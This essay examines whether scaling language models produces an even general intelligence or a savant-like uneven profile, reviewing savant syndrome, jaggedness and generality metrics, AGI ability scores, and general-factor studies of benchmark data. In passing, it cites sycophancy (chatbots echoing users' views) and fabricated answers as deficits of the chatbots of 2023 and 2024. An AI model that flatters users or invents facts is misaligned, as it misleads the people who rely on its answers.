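# Can general intelligence be scaled up in a single system without savant-like unevenness?

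## What the question asks: savants, general ability and scale

Large language models are the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing the computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used in training, or the computation a model uses to produce an answer. The resulting systems are capable in many fields, but not equally. The Indian Express reported that systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. A few months later, when a man had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, leading chatbots advised him to walk there. Further scaling might improve such a system in every field, or it might produce something like a savant, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people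 find easy.

A system's capability profile is its level of performance on each task or ability in a stated set. A savant profile has at least one ability far above the human level and at least one well below it. The word "savant" comes from a condition in people.

### Savant syndrome and its names

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which a person with a developmental or cognitive disability also has an extraordinary skill. Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, puts most of these skills in five areas: music, art, calendar calculating, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial ability. Savants usually have one such skill, and they always have a deep but very narrow memory along with it. Treffert estimates that about one in ten autistic people has savant skills, and that half of savants have some disability other than autism.

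A calendar calculator can name the weekday of a date, such as Wednesday for 6 November 1974, almost at once. According to The Psychologist, these people often struggle with maths, so they are unlikely to be working through a complicated formula. The calendar has regularities that a person could pick up. A date moves forward by one weekday from one year to the next, or by two when a leap day intervenes. Over 28 years the shifts normally add up to 28 + 7 = 35 days, exactly five weeks, so the weekdays repeat, and 6 November 2002 was also a Wednesday. The full pattern repeats every 400 years.

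Researchers disagree about where the skill comes from. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* attributes it to practice, arguing that people preoccupied with calendars extract the calendar's cycles from them, and notes that the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway had the skill without any disability. Treffert thinks that most savants never studied the calendar and that they inherit the knowledge, a conjecture he calls genetic memory. Aitken and Conway at least show that people can acquire the skill by ordinary means.

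Only some savants outperform the general population. Treffert distinguishes three levels of savant skill: "splinter skills", such as memorising number plates or train timetables; talents that stand out among the person's peers; and "prodigious" skills, which would count as genius in anyone. Only the prodigious savant matches a savant profile in a machine, because the definition compares the machine's best ability with the human level rather than with the machine's own average.

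Parents and teachers have sometimes feared that a general education would make a savant lose the special skill. The fear goes back to Nadia, a child artist whom Lorna Selfe described in 1977. Nadia lost her ability to draw realistically over the years when she received intensive help with language. Treffert regards her as an exception. In the many savants he knew, training the talent also improved language and social skills. Researchers have a similar worry about neural networks, the type of program that includes language models. They call it interference when training a network on one task makes it worse at another.

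The condition was once called "idiot savant". Treffert credits the term to the physician John Langdon Down, who lectured on ten cases in 1887, but Down wrote that the term "has been given" to such cases, which suggests it was already in use. One of Down's patients could build model ships from drawings but could not understand a sentence unless someone broke it into parts for him. "Idiot" was then a medical classification for severe intellectual disability. It is now an insult, and it was often inaccurate, since most savants have measured IQs between 50 and 70 and a few score 125 or more. Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" as a replacement in 1988.

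The replacement term also has critics. Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, objects to the idea that the skill appears despite a general lack of intelligence. He argues that in autistic people it appears because of their autism, and he would rather speak of autistic people who are good at things. Clinicians also use labels that describe the pattern rather than the person. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, include "peaks of abilities" and "uneven cognitive profile" in their list of such labels. These two are the closest to what people mean when they call a machine a savant.

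### Narrow, uneven and even systems

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess better than any person and did nothing else. Specialists call such a system narrow. A narrow system's abilities are extremely uneven when measured across everything people do, but nobody built it to do those other things, and few would call it a savant.

A language model is different because it attempts nearly everything. The same network drafts contracts, corrects programs and explains jokes, but it does some of these far better than others. Schneider (2024) introduced the term "savant system" for this case in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. She distinguishes two meanings of general intelligence. In the looser sense, a being is generally intelligent if it integrates material across senses and topics and responds flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do. In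 the stricter sense, which she calls "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system must match the cognitive abilities of a normal human. She considers today's chatbots general only in the looser sense. She calls them savant systems because they combine significant deficits with extreme capabilities relative to humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a shorter version of her definition, in which some of a savant system's abilities fall below the standard of strict AGI and at least one exceeds it. Taken literally, this would include a system slightly below the standard in one ability and slightly above it in another. The words "far above" and "well below" in the definition of a savant profile exclude such mild cases.

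The deficits Schneider lists are hallucination (fabricated answers), sycophancy (a tendency to echo the user's views), biased content and erratic behaviour. Her examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so they illustrate the kinds of weakness she had in mind but are weak evidence about current models. Most of these deficits also do not mean that a system lacks an ability altogether. A chatbot that invents a court case may be inconsistent, citing real cases correctly most of the time.

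The third system, which is hypothetical, is equally good at everything. Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence", an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, comes close, but it could still exceed people by more in some fields than in others. Evenness also doesn't require high ability, since a system that performed every task at the level of a mediocre student would have a perfectly even profile.

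A system's floor is the level it reaches on nearly all tasks, and its spikes are the abilities far above that level. Schneider doubts that designers would ever remove a superhuman skill merely to make a system more like a person. If she is right, the spikes will remain, and a language model can lose its savant profile only if its weakest abilities rise to near the human level.

### The word "jagged"

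Researchers now more often describe this unevenness as "jagged". The word entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that *Organization Science* published in March 2026. They use the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to mean that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult.

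Their evidence was an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) gives the main results. On 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% higher-quality work than those without it. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two GPT-4 groups.

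The researchers had designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail at it. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed and that skilled professionals did not reliably notice when they faced one, but it cannot show how common those tasks were. The drop of 19 percentage points also does not measure GPT-4's own ability, because it was measured in people working with the model and may depend on how readily they followed bad advice.

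Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. On 25 July 2024 he posted that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, pointed Karpathy to the 2023 paper within three minutes, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it before. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired the term.

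Karpathy also drew a contrast with people, writing that much knowledge and problem-solving ability in the human brain is "highly correlated and improve[s] linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". This implies both that people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, and that a child's abilities grow together. Either claim could be true without the other, and savants are an exception to at least the first. Karpathy made the observation in a post and gave no data for it, but it clearly describes the pattern that language models seem to violate. For the purposes of measurement, jaggedness is how widely a system's strengths and weaknesses are spread when each is compared with human performance.

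### How developers build and test a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters, of which a large model has many billions, so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. The training loss, the average error of the model's predictions, shows how well it is going:

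L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of fragments and p is the probability the model gave to the fragment xₜ, given everything before it. A correct fragment given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, from recipes to proofs, so it can fall steadily while performance on particular tasks changes in different ways.

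Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so developers train it further to make it an assistant that answers questions. They fine-tune it on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as well-written answers to requests. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores sometimes reflect the preferences of human raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they come from an automatic check, which works well for mathematics and code because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests. It is much harder to write an automatic check for tact or good judgement.

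Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. For years most of it went into training, but newer models can also use a lot of it on a single question by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often compare the scores with those of people who took the same test.

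### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who say that AI progress is smooth can mean quite different things.

"General intelligence" may mean that a system's abilities are all at about the same level relative to humans. The comparison with savants casts doubt on whether a system can be general in this sense.

They may mean that ability grows gradually with scale, so that a model with ten times the compute is somewhat better and no skill appears suddenly. An emergent ability, by contrast, seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Gradual growth can still be uneven. If arithmetic improved by ten points with each generation and planning by one, both would grow gradually and the gap between them would widen. A dozen abilities could also jump at the same moment and leave the profile as even as before.

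Or they may mean that performance is stable from one attempt or one version to the next. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly every time they take a test. One misses the same ten questions each time, and the other misses a different ten each time. The first has a fixed gap in its abilities, which a user can learn to avoid. The second can answer all hundred questions but lacks reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds on tasks within its ability. Performance can also be unstable across versions, if a new version scores higher overall but can no longer do something the old one could.

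### The argument for even growth

The case for expecting scaling to produce a broad and even system rests on five premises.

1. A common ability lifts most tasks. Reading a contract, fixing a program and planning a journey all draw on something shared, and a model with more of it does better at nearly all of them. Psychologists describe a similar pattern in human test scores with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests.

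2. This ability rises gradually with scale. More compute, data and parameters bring steady gains, so that developers can forecast a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones.

3. Training spreads gains beyond what it rewards. A model that practises on mathematics and code also improves at tasks for which no automatic check exists, such as weighing evidence or advising a client.

4. One network can hold the gains without some displacing others. Its parameters have room for every skill at once, and interference stays small or shrinks as the network grows.

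5. Reliability keeps pace with peak ability. As the hardest problem that a model can solve gets harder, its failures on easier ones become rarer.

Therefore scaling yields a single system that is broadly capable, has an even profile and performs consistently.

The common ability and the spread of training gains separately support the claim that the profile will be broad and even. Developers can train directly on only a small part of what people do, so if practice on checkable tasks improved only those tasks, reinforcement learning would add isolated strengths and leave the weakest abilities at the level they reached in pretraining. Gradual growth supports the forecast, because if abilities arrived abruptly, an even profile at one scale would be a poor guide to the profile at the next. The premise about a single network rules out the possibility that breadth requires a collection of specialised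 models. Without the last premise, a system could have even average scores and still fail unpredictably on any given task.

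## How to measure an uneven profile

Raw test scores cannot show how uneven a model is. If a model gets 80% on a law exam and 60% on a set of visual puzzles, it may be better at law, or the exam may be easier. If people average 50% on the exam and 95% on the puzzles, the model is better than the average person on the exam and worse on the puzzles. Measuring unevenness requires a common scale across tasks. Researchers have built such scales from human scores, problem difficulty, and the abilities each problem requires.

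### The jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a method for measuring unevenness that uses human scores. It leaves the measurement of actual models to future research.

The calculation starts with a list of tasks, which can cover cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the work people give to AI systems. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have ten to twenty main categories, while the European Commission's catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries. The evaluator also picks a human reference group, either average adults or experts.

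The next step converts the model's score on each task into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's own scores vary. The formula also clips the result at a limit C:

zᵢ′ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. If C is 3, any z-score above 3 becomes 3 and any below −3 becomes −3. Clipping stops one very high score from dominating the result. It also keeps the z-score finite on tasks that no person can do.

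The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

J = √[(1/N) · Σ (zᵢ′ − z̄′)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J lies between 0 and C, and is 0 when the model is at the same distance from the human average on every task. The formula compares each of the model's scores with the human average for that task, so a model with exactly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would score 0.

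Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
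| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38, so by these figures the newer model is better and more even.

Two tasks can illustrate the method but are too few to establish a trend. J was also likely to fall on these two because both tests have a maximum score. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most another 0.51 in mathematics. A perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57, so it could gain up to 2.59 there. A model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on harder problems.

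The z-scores are more useful than J for identifying a savant profile. If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles, which comes close to a savant profile. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tests, so it had no savant profile on these tasks, although its J was well above 0.

### Where the index can mislead

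A system has a J of 0 if it is two standard deviations below the human average on every task, or two above it on every task. Morris and colleagues intend this, since J measures the spread of the scores and the average z-score measures their level.

Even the average and J together are not enough to identify a savant. Suppose a system has a z-score of 2 on nine tasks and −2 on the tenth. Its average is 1.6 and its J is 1.2. Another system with a z-score of 2.8 on half of its tasks and 0.4 on the other half has the same average and J, but it is above the human average on every task. To find savants, an evaluator has to look at the highest and lowest z-scores and decide how far from zero they must be.

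Clipping can make a very uneven system look smooth. If a system's z-scores on three tasks are 4, 12 and 40, clipping at 3 turns all of them into 3, and J falls from 15.4 to 0. This doesn't matter when looking for savants, because a system that far above people on every task has no weakness of the relevant kind. But clipping also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a model's z-score in mathematics rises from 3 to 30 while its z-score on visual puzzles rises from −1 to −0.5. The gap between them grows from 4 to 30.5, but J with clipping falls from 2 to 1.75.

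Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people (a z-score of 2.3 or 3.1). They also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. But using it instead of the standard deviation in the last step would give 0 for the system with nine strengths and one severe weakness, because a single exception doesn't affect the median.

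The measured unevenness also depends on which people the models are compared with. The worked example compares Gemini's mathematics with that of contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but its visual reasoning with that of ordinary people. Most adults would solve few AIME problems, so if the baseline were average adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

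A mixed baseline may be appropriate, because people who call a machine a savant often mean that it outperforms specialists at one task and fails at another that almost anyone can do. But the evaluator has to decide in advance which baseline to use for each task, or that choice will determine how uneven the profile looks.

Dividing by the human standard deviation also magnifies failures on easy tasks. If people average 99% on a task with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 95% has a z-score of −4. Whether such a model should count as well below people depends on how serious an error is.

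The choice of tasks can create a weakness or hide one. Suppose an evaluator added eight more mathematics tests to the example, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on each. Its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, without any change in the model. An evaluator could also merge mathematics and visual puzzles into one category called "reasoning", in which the model would score 0.49 and appear slightly better than people. Choosing tasks because current models fail them, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose their business case, would instead make weaknesses look larger.

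J also describes only one kind of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several others, including larger models doing worse on a test, more computation lowering accuracy, and performance collapsing as problems get harder. J doesn't account for the difficulty of a problem, because each task contributes a single score.

### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, base their measure on difficulty. They consider a system fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. They treat the level itself separately and call it capability. A savant has high capability and low generality, while an assistant that could do a wide range of simple things and nothing else would have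 low capability and high generality.

Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To measure generality, they also weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S

The spread is zero if the system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows as more of the system's successes lie among hard problems while easier ones remain unsolved. Three imaginary systems with the same capability show the difference, on a scale where difficulty runs from 0 to 8:

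| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem below difficulty 4, none above | 4 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| No problem below difficulty 4, every problem above | 4 | 5.7 | 0.18 |

If a test has equally many problems at each difficulty, a language model that fails only the trivial ones can get the same average score as one that fails only the hardest. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) uses this as an argument against evaluating language models by averages, since a user would have to treat the two models very differently.

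The method can also reverse a judgement based on the spread of scores across tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two systems that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first earns some credit on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The variance of scores is 0.016 for the first and 0.203 for the second, so the first looks far more even. Sorting the problems by difficulty shows that the second system solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. The first fails some problems at every level of difficulty, because it cannot solve any from one of the four subject areas. It looked even only because each task contained problems from several areas.

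They found a similar result in real programs. They compared 12 programs with 48 people on a test that asks for the missing letter in a series. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic progressions, had high capability but less generality than most of the people. Like savants on a very small scale, these two solved difficult series that followed their kind of pattern and failed simple series that followed another.

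The result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. For the letter series, the researchers used a mathematical estimate of how much information and computation a solution needs, which also predicted well what people found hard. They also allow evaluators to call a problem difficult if most of the tested systems fail it. With language models, this could hide the unevenness the measure is supposed to find. If all models fail a puzzle that children can solve, the puzzle counts as hard, and failing it does not lower any model's generality. A test for savant-like unevenness would therefore need to base difficulty on what people find hard.

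The measure also cannot distinguish fixed gaps from poor reliability. A system that always solves the same half of the problems at every difficulty gets the same Γ as one that solves each problem on half of its attempts. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same problems.

### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published profiles of individual language models. By its definition, an AI counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test divides intelligence into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

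| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the profile did not become more even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1, and the gap between the best and worst ability grew from 8 points to 10. Some caution is needed because GPT-4 scored several of its zeros because the tested version could not process images or sound at all, and adding a new kind of input is different from improving an existing ability.

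GPT-5's scores also varied within the ten abilities. It got full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses. It could transcribe speech but scored zero for recognising rhythm. All its points for memory retrieval came from producing ideas fluently, and none from avoiding made-up facts.

Its zero for long-term memory storage means that it cannot learn from experience as a person does, for example by learning a colleague's preferences on Monday and applying them on Friday. This is because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Developers work around the problem by giving the model a very long text to read, which can include notes and earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient, will not scale to work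 that takes days or weeks, and make a system look more general than it is.

Someone who only wants to know what a product can do may reasonably disagree. If search tools prevent most made-up facts, the system is accurate enough for that user, even if the model inside it is weak. Morris and colleagues allow for both views by distinguishing the jaggedness of a model from that of a system with its tools. A comparison over time has to measure the same one throughout, or adding a search engine will look like an improvement in the model's memory.

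Like J, these scores can hide a savant, though for a different reason. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult who has mastered the field, so a 10 in mathematics could belong to a good student or to a system that outperforms every mathematician. The profile therefore shows weaknesses but not strengths above that level. GPT-5's zero in memory storage is the kind of weakness a savant profile requires, but evidence of an exceptional strength has to come from another source.

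The scores also depend on judgement, both in grading each ability by hand from task descriptions and in giving every ability the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely impaired.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a way to check how stable such a profile is. The evaluator repeats the ten tests under changed conditions, such as with delays or without supporting tools, and calculates the correlation between the old and new profiles. A high correlation means that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is similar. The correlation can stay high even if every score drops, so the evaluator also compares the average scores. If a model's strengths shift whenever the conditions change, it has no stable profile, and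 it would be misleading to call it a savant after one round of testing.

### Rating what each question requires

A model may score low on a reasoning test because it reasons badly, or because it lacks the specialist knowledge or careful reading that the questions also require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to separate these causes by rating the questions before they rate the models.

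Their system is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or more. One well-known psychological test question is where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it while Sally is away. This question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

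GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of these questions, and the model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. They then fit a curve to the success rate at each level. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3, so it should answer about half of the questions at level 4.3 correctly, and a larger share of the easier ones. Adding hard questions to the test would lower its average score but leave this estimate roughly unchanged.

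The profiles can explain particular failures. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is at level 2 in the second ability and the question requires level 4. Its strength in the third ability doesn't help. A savant would repeatedly fail in this way on questions that depend on its weak abilities, even when they require little of anything else.

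The researchers tested whether the ratings predict success on individual questions, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures. Predictions based on the ratings averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, and reached 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on entirely unfamiliar benchmarks. The model's overall accuracy, which is what benchmarks usually report, scores 0.5 because it predicts the same chance of success for every question. None of the other approaches to measuring unevenness has comparable evidence.

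ADeLe also gives reason to doubt that many tests measure the abilities they are named for. In a 2026 essay on the method, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions require. By the team's criteria, nine of them did not properly measure any of the intended abilities. This is a problem for J, which relies on test names being accurate. For example, a valley labelled "logical reasoning" could actually be a gap in knowledge.

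An ADeLe profile with very high levels on some scales and very low levels on others would suggest a savant. But the scales do not depend on any population, so an evaluator would have to give people the same questions to see which levels are above or below human level. The ADeLe Team considers this independence an advantage over factor analysis, which derives abilities from the scores of many models and can give a different answer when models are added.

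Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. But the results do show that different ways of developing a model improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds improved most in models that write out intermediate steps, including some small ones trained on a larger model's answers. These small models had fairly good reasoning but little knowledge.

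The method is weakest on the abilities that matter most for finding savants. The first version covers only text, and the benchmarks contained few questions that require spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds. The estimates for understanding other minds used only about 300 of the 16,108 questions. Most people use these abilities without effort, but a model could be far worse at them than its profile suggests.

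## Is there one general ability to scale?

The argument for even growth assumes that a common ability improves performance on most tasks. If that is true, models that are better at mathematics should usually be better at law, programming and reading too. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same benchmarks and checking whether the scores correlate. The method comes from research on human intelligence.

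### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together in a perfect line. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single variable, general intelligence or g, which every test draws on to some extent.

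Test scores correlate, and g is one explanation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical summary of the scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that psychometric g can exist without psychological g. On his account, each test draws on a sample from many small, independent abilities, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 such abilities of equal importance and each test draws on 50 at random. Two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at 25/50 = 0.5, which is about what psychologists find.

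In 1927, Spearman also suggested that the general factor weakens at high ability, which he called the law of diminishing returns. On this hypothesis, people of low ability tend to do badly on everything, while very able people differ more in what they are good at. Ilić and Gignac note that psychologists find a general factor at all levels of ability, so the hypothesis concerns only the factor's strength. If the hypothesis held for language models too, test scores would correlate less among the strongest models, and a high general score would be a weaker predictor of any particular skill.

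### How to extract a common dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to look for a general factor. Suppose a group of models takes K tests. The researcher converts each score into a z-score, this time relative to the other models rather than to people. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the z-scores that varies most from model to model:

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K,  with v₁² + v₂² + … + v_K² = 1

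This sum is the first principal component. If all the weights are positive and similar, a model gets a high G by doing well on everything, and G is a general factor. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

Each z-score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. The first component's share is its own variance, λ₁, divided by K. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share is

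λ₁/K = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K

With twelve tests, this gives 8% when r is 0, 54% when r is 0.5 and 81% when r is 0.79. Reporting that one component explains 80% of the variance therefore mostly restates that the tests correlate at about 0.8. In people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60%.

PCA always produces a first component, even from random numbers. To avoid mistaking noise for a real component, researchers use parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is clearly larger than the corresponding one in random data of the same size. Many studies use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variance unique to each test and looks for factors in the variance the tests share. The percentages of variance it explains are only roughly comparable with those from PCA.

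### What studies of language models found

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found several abilities. They analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Factor analysis gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variance, but 29 models are few for this method and the fit was poor.

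The three factors also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, and larger models scored higher on all of them. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which suggests that a change in training can improve one ability at the expense of another.

Larger samples produced a single dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies, and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Correlations between test scores averaged 0.73, and the general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support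 a second.

These figures are higher than the human ones, but the models are less independent of one another than people are. Many models in a public repository are modified versions of the same few originals, trained on much the same text.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its methods note swaps these two numbers, apparently by mistake.) A coding test therefore predicts how models will rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts how they will rank on another coding test. Some of the correlations may be based on as few as five models.

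The common dimension is weaker in a more varied set of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks include tests of games, video and computer use. The first component explained only about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, gave positive weights to agentic tasks (which require a series of actions) and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

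The most recent data come from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a leaderboard captured in July 2026. The paper covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, with scores on all twelve selected benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The four benchmarks that simulate paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a separate factor, so models that did well on academic tests also tended to do well on simulated work.

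Zhu then predicted the scores on each of these four benchmarks from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, where the scores have a variance of about 1. Three factors predicted better than one with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. Other dimensions may well exist in these data, but they add little to the predictions from the general factor.

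### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G in AGI"

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to examine whether the general factor has changed over time. Nineteen had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. Later models scored higher on it, so the level of general ability did not fall.

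What fell was the share of variance that the component explained among models released at about the same time. These are his results for four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
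| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

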